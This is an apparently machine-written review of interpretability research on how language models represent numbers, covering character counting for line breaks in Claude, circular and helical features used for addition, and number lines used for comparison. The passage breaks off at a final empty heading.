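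The researchers removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### Measuring the curve

A linear probe reads the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, although the counts don't lie on a line. Averaging the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 centroids, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The centroids trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and is more tangled in the next three.

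The first six components hold 95% of the count curve's variance, but on a long path of mutually perpendicular steps they would already hold about 91%, by the formula for random walks. The small number of components therefore hardly distinguishes the count curve from a sequence with no structure except its order.

The researchers also looked for the count in a dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. On the word "called" in the example, the active features are those for counts of about 35–55 and 45–65. Activations rebuilt from the ten features follow the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the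 features. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the ten features are probably not an accident of one dictionary.

Finally, the researchers trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, and its root-mean-square error was 5 characters. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 corresponds to an error of about 5.3 characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, so the classifier is hardly more accurate, even though it doesn't assume a line. Its outputs do show ringing, meaning that each one rises slightly again some distance from its own count.

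### Turning one curve against another

The model has to compare the count with the line width, and it does so in its attention heads. Each head turns the current activation h into a query W_Q h, and each earlier activation h′ into a key W_K h′, using two learned matrices. It then attends most to the earlier tokens with the highest scores:

score = (W_Q h)·(W_K h′)

The newline tokens represent the width of the line they end on a separate curve. The researchers also trained classifiers for line width, then compared the direction for each character count with the direction for each width. They made this comparison in the residual stream and again after applying the matrices of a "boundary head", which becomes active near the end of a line.

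| Where the directions are compared | Best match | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Count equal to width | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head | Count slightly below width | About 1 |
| Random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

The boundary head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width.

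A head couldn't do this if the counts and widths lay on straight lines. Let i be the count and k the width. The head can rescale each and add a constant, which gives a score of (a·i + b)(c·k + d). For any given width, the score only rises or only falls as the count grows, so it can't peak near the end of the line. With the plain product i × k, a count of 25 in a 100-character line gets the same score as a count of 50 in a 50-character line. Both products are 2,500, but the longer line has 75 characters left and the shorter one has none.

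Now put the counts and widths on a circle, 2 degrees apart, and let the head turn the counts forward by 10 degrees. The score becomes

cos(2° × (i + 5 − k))

and peaks when exactly five characters remain, for every width. The peak is broad, but adding circles that turn two and three times as fast makes it narrower. The table shows the scores on a 50-character line. The last column averages the three circles, which take up six dimensions together.

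| Count | Characters left | Product | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 500 | 0.34 | −0.43 |
| 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 15 | 1,750 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Claude's curve is close to this idealised version. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The waves don't capture how the curve stretches at larger counts.

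The example shows that a straight line fails for this kind of comparison, but not that it would fail for the whole task. A head that always attended to the previous newline could copy the width into the current activation, and a later layer could subtract the count from it, which works when both are represented along straight lines.

### From three heads to a decision

One boundary head can't track the number of characters left precisely enough, since one head's output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. The model uses three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. One head's output changes most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, another's at 10–20, and the third's at 5–15. Each output varies almost entirely along one dimension, but their sum follows an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the subspace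 for characters remaining.

The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the layers, the researchers averaged activations for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately.

This makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. If we treat both curves as straight lines along perpendicular unit vectors u and v, then with r characters remaining and a next word of length ℓ, including its space, the activation contains r·u + ℓ·v. Its dot product with u − v is r − ℓ. In the example, 8 characters remain. "Aluminum" needs 9, so the result is −1 and the line should break. "Tin" needs 4, so the result is 4 and the word fits. A flat boundary at zero separates the two cases. Straight lines allow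 this subtraction, and it probably works here because the range is so small.

On real text, the boundary the researchers derived from the averages had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if we pick at random one position that needs a newline and one that doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model expects a different word from the one in the text. The researchers also think the model must have another mechanism for words made of several tokens, but they didn't find it.

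### How several heads build the curve

The count itself comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. To see why it takes several of them, consider a simple design with a single head. The head pays a fixed share of attention α to each token since the last newline and the rest to the newline itself, which contributes nothing. Each token of length ℓ contributes a vector ℓ·u. After j tokens, the output is

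α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)·u

which is proportional to the character count. This works until the attention runs out after 1/α tokens, but the result is a straight line.

Claude's heads use a rougher method, in which each attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head in the first layer makes this change after about four tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output raises the evidence for counts of 5–20 and lowers it for 30–80. By the time its attention has left the newline completely, the line has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so its output indicates a count of 40. The head then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

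The other heads make the change at different distances from the newline. Each head in the first layer writes roughly along a single direction, but their sum follows a curve because the directions differ and the heads take over from one another. The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second layer refines the first layer's estimate. The researchers left out the MLP layers, which affect the count only about a quarter as much as attention does.

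The model seems to compute line widths in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads. The researchers didn't work out how it combines the widths of several earlier lines, which matters when those lines have different lengths.

### Removing, replacing and disrupting the count

To test whether the model uses the curve's subspace, the researchers removed the top principal components of the count centroids from a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. As a control, the researchers removed random subspaces of the same size, but this is a weak comparison because those subspaces hold little variance. The fact that the damage was limited to newlines is better evidence that the model uses the subspace, since general damage to the activations would also have affected other tokens.

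They then changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum example from 42 to other values v:

h′ = h − c(42) + c(v)

They applied this to the last two tokens at three adjacent early layers, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line. The same kind of replacement worked later in the model, in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

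These experiments show that the model uses the count, and they do more than change a finished answer at a late layer. But inserting an average activation would work for any layout that keeps the counts distinct, as it would for weekdays. The evidence that the model uses the curve's shape comes from the boundary heads' matrices. A more direct test would rotate a boundary head's queries by the equivalent of five more characters and check whether the line breaks also move by five characters.

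The researchers also used their account of the counting heads to disrupt the count. In records of code changes, `@@` marks a place where a new line count might start, and some counting heads attend to it as if it were a newline. Inserting `@@` into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the real newline and disrupted the prediction.

As a control, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token. A few, such as `>>` and `}}`, were highly disruptive, and most of these came from code. The more a string disrupted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to lower the probability of a newline. This supports the claim that these heads do the counting, although code symbols might also lead the model to predict a different kind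 of text, with different line breaks.

### Does the result carry over to other models?

The method relied on knowing which variable to look for. The researchers first tried using only probes and patching, beginning with probes for a single number. They made little progress because they didn't yet distinguish the current count from the line width. They found the right variables only after they used dictionary features to identify them. They describe the result as an existence proof rather than a general recipe.

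The neat curves are also averages over many texts. An error of 5 characters in the early layers means individual activations scatter around the curve. The researchers didn't study how the model handles this uncertainty.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) reports similar curves in open-weight models. The best probe in each of seven models had an R² between 0.36 and 0.87 and was never in the first two layers, unlike in Claude. The top three components held 94–98% of the centroids' variance in every model except GPT-2, where they held 79%. A path of perpendicular steps would give about 83%. Even the largest version of GPT-2 predicted only 20% of newlines correctly, compared with 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the ability.

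T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters left on the line was always about 150 minus the count. A probe trained on these texts can't separate the two quantities. The fitted helices in the three strongest models complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the range of the data. This suggests that the period depends on the range of counts analysed and isn't a fixed property of the model.

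In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's line breaks fell from the correct width. Removing the top three components of the count centroids raised the average error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. But removing three probe directions chosen to show a helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The helix fitted individual activations well for counts of 20–150, with an R² of 0.69, but the R² fell to 0.18 when the range extended to 300.

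Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to make the counts at layer 5 follow a chosen shape, without training the model on its line breaks. The table gives the average error over widths up to 300.

| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, along one direction | 7.9 |
| Circle | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
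| Helix in a random three-dimensional subspace | 10.6 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix did best among the shapes, but it was only slightly better than a single direction. Most of the improvement seems to come from making the count clearer rather than from representing it along a curve. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. These results don't contradict the rotation in Claude, but they show that finding a helix in another model doesn't establish that the model relies on it in the same way.

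The closest match to the rotation comes from a different task, writing sentences with a given number of words. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on this task and found three heads in one layer that responded at different but overlapping distances from the end, much like Claude's boundary heads. On random strings of equal length, the heads' keys for the target length and their queries for the current position lay on matching curves. In two heads, keys and queries matched best roughly where the position equalled the target length. The third tended to match positions with longer targets, so it responded earlier.

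Dunefsky and colleagues also replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with activations from prompts containing shorter strings. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. This shows where the model stores the target length, but the evidence for the alignment still comes from comparing vectors. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so the replication isn't fully independent. The mechanism may not extend to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar found no coherent rearrangement of number size in the heads they examined, and Hindupur and colleagues found number comparisons that mostly use straight directions.

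## Do models add by moving around circles?

The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare two quantities by rotating one curve onto another. A model could also use rotation to add. If the months sit 30 degrees apart on a circle, rotating August's position by 180 degrees gives February, six months later. Rotation needs no extra step to pass December, whereas ordinary addition gives 8 + 6 = 14, which must then be converted to 2 for February. Language models do arrange the months in a circle, but showing that they add by moving around it has proved much harder.

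### Features that don't split into lines

Any two numbers can be plotted against each other, so a two-dimensional picture may just show two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is latitude and longitude.
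- **Mixture:** b is fixed at 0 for some of the inputs, and these don't overlap with the rest. Their example is dog breeds that each have their own axis.

An evenly covered circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its height to at most two values. Also, no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure reducibility by degree. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b (how much one reveals about the other) over 1,000 rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line:

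M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]), with ε = 0.1

A cross with half its points on each axis has an M of at least 0.5, while an evenly covered circle has an M of about 0.22. Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon have an M of 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line can go through two of them. Read strictly, the definition counts those seven points as a mixture, so the weekdays pass only if the index is used instead.

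Engels and colleagues searched for such features by clustering the directions in sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty is lower when an autoencoder places many directions around a circle than when it uses the same two for every point, so neighbouring directions on a circle tend to be similar. The researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combination of the two indices. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found weekdays and months, but no other clear cases.

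### Putting a different day on the circle

A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle without being able to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 weekdays and 10 months right, about as many as expected from guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 weekdays and 125 months right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

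They then changed the starting day in the two larger models. They reduced the activations at the starting day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe C to place each day α at the point

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

To insert another day α′, they used

h′ = h̄ + C⁺(circle(α′) − Ch̄)

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and C⁺ maps a point in the plane back to an activation. This removes everything specific to the prompt at that token except the position on the circle. In the early layers, the change affected the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually had more effect than swapping all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that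 the angle encodes the day.

Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but the intervention supports a weaker claim. Suppose we rotate August's position on the circle by 30 degrees at the August token. If the model adds by rotation, its answer to "six months after August" should change from February to March. But the answer should also change to March if later layers decode the new position as September and add 9 and 6. The intervention changes an input to the calculation, so every correct method of adding would give the same result.

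Later evidence suggests that the model represents days as separate items. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a day towards its neighbours in Mistral, which suggested a continuous scale of time. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did.

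Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral's layer 25 represents the answer as a circle at the last token. The circle became visible only after they used regression to remove the variation explained by the starting day and the number of days. They took it as a sign that the late layers may use trigonometry. However, a model could also calculate the answer some other way and then arrange it in a circle.

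### How circles can add 6 and 8

A Fourier feature with period T places a number n at the angle 360° × n/T on a circle. A single circle can't distinguish numbers that differ by a whole period, so a model needs several with different periods. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explainer from the interpretability company Goodfire, works through 6 + 8 with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The table also includes a period of 100.

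| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14, 114, … |

The first three circles give the last digit, but 4, 14 and 24 land on the same point of each. The circle with period 100 separates them, but it places neighbouring numbers only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13. The circle with period 2 puts 13 and 14 on opposite sides, which shows how the short periods refine the rough answer that the long ones give.

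Adding angles takes more than adding vectors. The "clock" algorithm, which researchers first proposed for small networks trained on modular addition, multiplies coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For the period of 10, 6 is at (−0.809, −0.588) and 8 is at (0.309, −0.951). The formulas give (−0.809, 0.588), which is the position of 4. A rival method, called "pizza", doubles the angle halfway between α and β. Both methods use circles, so finding circles doesn't show which one a model uses.

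### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for these features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations after its first layer had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, while PC1 increased roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and modelled the activation for a number a as

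h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, a circle that moves steadily along a line. With four periods, the circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix.

They compared the helix with other nine-term descriptions by patching GPT-J. They gave the model a sum a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the point that each fitted description assigns to a, and measured how much the score for the answer a + b rose. The table gives each description's largest effect at any layer, as a percentage of the largest effect of inserting the real activation for a. The circles are the helix without its linear term, and the polynomial uses powers of a up to a⁹.

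| Task | Helix | Circles | Nine PCs | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than nine principal components and more than twice as well as the polynomial. The linear term contributed little. For numbers from 0 to 99, the sine with period 100 alone explains 61% of the variance in the number, so the line and the slowest circle largely overlap. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The ribbon that Kumar and colleagues favoured is one refinement of the helix.

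Kantamneni and Tegmark used stronger controls than many studies of this kind. The helix still outperformed the principal components on numbers they had left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring information about a and b to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. This evidence is closer to the calculation than the work on calendar circles, because it concerns the token and layers where the sum first appears. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't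 isolate the multiplications that the clock algorithm requires, and the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. An error of 10 leaves the position on the three short circles unchanged, so we'd expect these mistakes if the model determined the last digit accurately but the rough size poorly.

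To add accurately using positions on a straight line, a model would need to place numbers very precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time. Noise explains most of the gap. An R² of 0.997 on the numbers 0 to 99 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number and 2.2 for a sum of two. If the errors are roughly normal, the result falls within 0.5 of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

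Learning to add doesn't always produce circles, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the result depends on how the text is split into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) affects which one the model learns.

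### Six months after August is fourteen

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts that researchers expected models to use their month circles for calendar questions, because a circle with twelve positions wraps around automatically. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

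They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. At the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace transferred the starting month with 93% accuracy, and swapping another subspace transferred the number of months with 98% accuracy. After that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping a subspace for the answer succeeded 85% of the time. The other tasks showed the same shift at that layer.

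Feucht and colleagues then used probes to look for the circle. They found it at the starting month's token throughout the model, but couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probes searched only the top five principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the answer's circle only after subtracting the effects of the inputs, so the probes could have missed a faint circle at layer 18.

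Patching between calendar questions and sums is much better evidence. When Feucht and colleagues took the relevant subspace from "six months after August" and put it into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. The extra 100 makes sense because 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle whose period divides 100. Calendar questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September and would share a point on a twelve-month circle, but after patching they produced different numbers.

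Patching also worked in the other direction. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly for months, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues had trained the subspaces separately for each task, so the training can't have optimized them for transfer between tasks.

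### Steering and the 28 neurons

To test whether the shared representation consists of Fourier features, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums only. The probes read the sine and cosine of a + b for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer the model's answers to calendar questions, setting the angle on each period's circle to match a new sum. Setting the sum to 6, for example, should make the model answer "June".

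On average, the answers followed the target, but only when Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied by question, and steering largely failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". Goodfire acknowledges that this variation makes the account incomplete. The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so these experiments didn't test the conversion of 14 to February either.

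The neuron experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't enlarge anything. Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP (about 0.2% of its neurons) whose outputs lie mostly in the answer subspace for addition. They set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The calendar rows cover offsets up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons set to zero | All others set to zero | Chance |
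|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons did far more damage than removing all the rest. Accuracy stayed above chance, so other layers must also contribute.

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. In this type of MLP, a neuron multiplies two readings of the activation h:

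output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

where g, u and d are learned vectors and SiLU is a fixed nonlinear function. For the hours task, 17 of the neurons take one reading mostly from the starting time and the other mostly from the number of hours to add. In one neuron with period 5, for instance, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five. The second is high when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neurons with the same period together produce a vector that points to the correct sum on their circle. This comes closer to the multiplication step than the GPT-J study did, although the neurons don't calculate the clock formulas term by term.

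### Wrapping around the year

Llama-3.1-8B was always right when the month numbers added up to 12 or less, but only 68% accurate for sums from 13 to 24. If it were adding by rotating around a circle, it should be equally accurate in both ranges. Even when the model gave a wrong month, patching often revealed the right sum. For "twenty months after October", for instance, it could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

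This difficulty may depend on the prompt. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, correctly answered 77 of the 78 month questions that count past December. They took the highest-scoring month name as the answer, which may have helped. Even so, the result makes the errors in Llama-3.1-8B weaker evidence against a circle.

For weekdays, patching worked best if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they can't explain this. Part of the conflict may arise because they steered periods 2, 5 and 10, which fix only the last digit. If Monday is 5, the sums from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, and their last digits run from 0 to 6, the same numbers those days have when Saturday is 0. This doesn't explain why Monday would be 5.

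### Which circle does the work?

The studies found circles at different stages of the calculation:

| Token and layer | Quantity | Layout | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month or day, early layers | Input | Circle of 12 or 7 | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Last token, layer 18 | Sum before wrapping | Base-10 circles | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Last token, layer 25 | Answer | Circle of 7 | Mistral 7B |
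| Last token, layer 28 | Answer | Circle of 12 or 7 | Llama-3.1-8B |

The last row comes from steering experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues. Their results are compatible with base-10 addition, because layer 28 comes after the conversion back to a calendar circle.

Engels and colleagues' claim that the models read the starting day or month from a circle still holds, but the further suggestion that the model adds by rotating that circle does not, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. No linear map can turn a plain circle with period 12 into one with period 5, so a nonlinear step must convert the month's position into base-10 features before the addition. The model could do this by recognising the month and looking up its number, which would also fit the step-like responses at layer 2. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model converts the sum back into a month.

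Mistral could still work differently. Engels and colleagues list its 19 wrong answers about months, and 18 are off by one month. A base-10 sum that is wrong by 10 would be off by two months, for example giving April (4) instead of February (14). Imprecise rotation would produce errors of one month, but so would counting the starting month as the first of the months to add.

A decisive test would compare both explanations on the same model and prompts, intervening at the last token just as the answer forms. Researchers could fit a twelve-month circle for the answer and base-10 circles for the sum, then move each by the equivalent of one month. The changes should be equally large and preserve the circles' natural size. If the model adds in base 10, only the change to the base-10 circles should reliably move the answer. Patching the result into an ordinary sum would then test whether the model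 distinguishes 9 from 21. Running both experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with the original prompts would show whether these earlier models add by moving around their calendar circles.

For other calculations too, researchers need to find the token and layer where the inputs combine before testing for a shape there. The layout at an input token shows how the model stores the input, but the model may convert the input to another layout before using it.

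## Which part of a number's representation is used to compare numbers?

Circles help a model add, but they are poorly suited to deciding which of two numbers is larger. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share the same point. A line can provide the small-to-large order that comparison requires. Researchers have described the number line inside language models in three ways.

| Description | Position of the value v | What it implies |
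|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | a + v·u | The step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100 |
| Logarithmic line | a + (log v)·u | The step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 50 to 100 |
| Monotonic direction in a small subspace | Larger values lie further along u, but also vary in other directions | Only the order is certain |

Any direction along which position always increases with the number can be used for comparison. If a number y has position f(y) along that direction, then f(y₁) − f(y₂) is positive exactly when y₁ is larger. The spacing affects only the size of the difference. On a logarithmic line, 12 and 22 are about five times as far apart as 82 and 92, so noise is more likely to reverse the comparison of 82 and 92.

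### Early edits along a direction

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 models for birth years, populations, latitudes and similar facts. They used partial least squares (PLS) regression to predict the model's numerical answer from its activations at the entity's name. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91.

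They then edited the activations along one direction at a time. Edits along the most orderly direction moved the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and eventually 2012. Another direction was less reliable, since a moderate step towards earlier years gave 1619 and a larger one gave 1888. For the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, the first step towards larger populations moved the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion.

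The edits also changed answers about properties they didn't target. Averaged across properties, the size of the edit had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the targeted answer and 0.58 with answers about other properties. Some of this overlap is expected, because people born later also tend to die later. But some directions may represent "a larger number", whatever the number describes. These results best fit the third description, a monotonic direction with no reliable spacing.

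*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) trained probes on numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The probes predicted log₂ of each number, so their success is evidence that the logarithm, rather than the value itself, is linearly readable. The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that uses only the number of digits already reaches about 0.99 if numbers are spread evenly within each length. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length. Probes on later layers did better, but none recovered even half of the numbers to within 1%. Adding the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's activations made the model's answers to sums larger in up to 73% of cases.

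El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked a model to compare numbers rather than state them, with questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. They shifted the activation at the second name along the first PLS direction for birth year. This flipped many more answers than shifting it along a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the advantage over random directions was small. They counted any changed answer, whether or not it changed as expected, and didn't study how the model makes the comparison.

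### Is the line compressed?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing directly. They grouped numbers around successive powers of ten, averaged each group's position along one direction, and calculated the ratio of each step between neighboring averages to the step before it. A ratio of 10 means even spacing, because 100 to 1,000 is ten times as far as 10 to 100. A ratio of 1 means logarithmic spacing, and a lower ratio means stronger compression.

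| Model | Ratio along PC1 | Ratio along the PLS direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The two methods give different results because PLS uses the numbers themselves as its target, so it favours directions along which large numbers are far apart. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the PCA result because PCA has no such target, and they conclude that supervised probes can hide compression.

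However, digit count could produce the same pattern. Each power of ten adds one digit, so a direction that encodes only the length of a number would have a ratio of about 1. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings matched in length to the tokenised numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, these strings were also nearly in order along PC1, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. The letter strings had less variance on PC1, so length doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain much of the spacing.

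*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* provides better evidence for compression, because the logarithm explained far more than digit count did. The paper compared the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences between logarithms explained 83–88% of the variance in these distances, while plain differences explained 14–32%. The logarithm also fit better at every layer of the Mistral and Qwen models in the main analysis.

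One possible cause is that small numbers are more common in text, so a network with limited capacity should space them further apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found that the frequency of a number n in a sample of web text falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. If spacing were proportional to frequency, the position of n would grow as n^0.23, and each tenfold step would be about 1.7 times as long as the previous one. The measured steps were nearly equal, so the models compress numbers more than this account predicts.

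We also can't tell from compression which part of the activation the model uses. At layer 5 of Llama, shifting activations along a magnitude direction changed comparisons 4.1 times as much as random shifts did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the factor was only 1.2. But with only 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit perfectly along many different directions, so the model could be using another one at layer 23.

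### The same order in different directions

The direction may also change with the task. *The Representational Geometry of Number* found that models arrange the numbers 1 to 9 similarly in different contexts, but along largely different directions in activation space. Rotating, shifting and scaling one context's arrangement to match another's left an average mismatch of about 0.01, compared with at least 0.077 when the numbers were shuffled. Yet in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of one context usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another.

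The same study reports an angle of 88.8 degrees between the directions for magnitude and for odd versus even, as evidence that the model encodes the two independently. But a right angle is likely anyway with these numbers, because the odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5. If the model spaces the numbers evenly, the difference between the two groups contains no difference in magnitude. Primes up to 9 are smaller on average than composites, and the angle between magnitude and primality was only 68.8 degrees.

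### How Qwen compares two numbers

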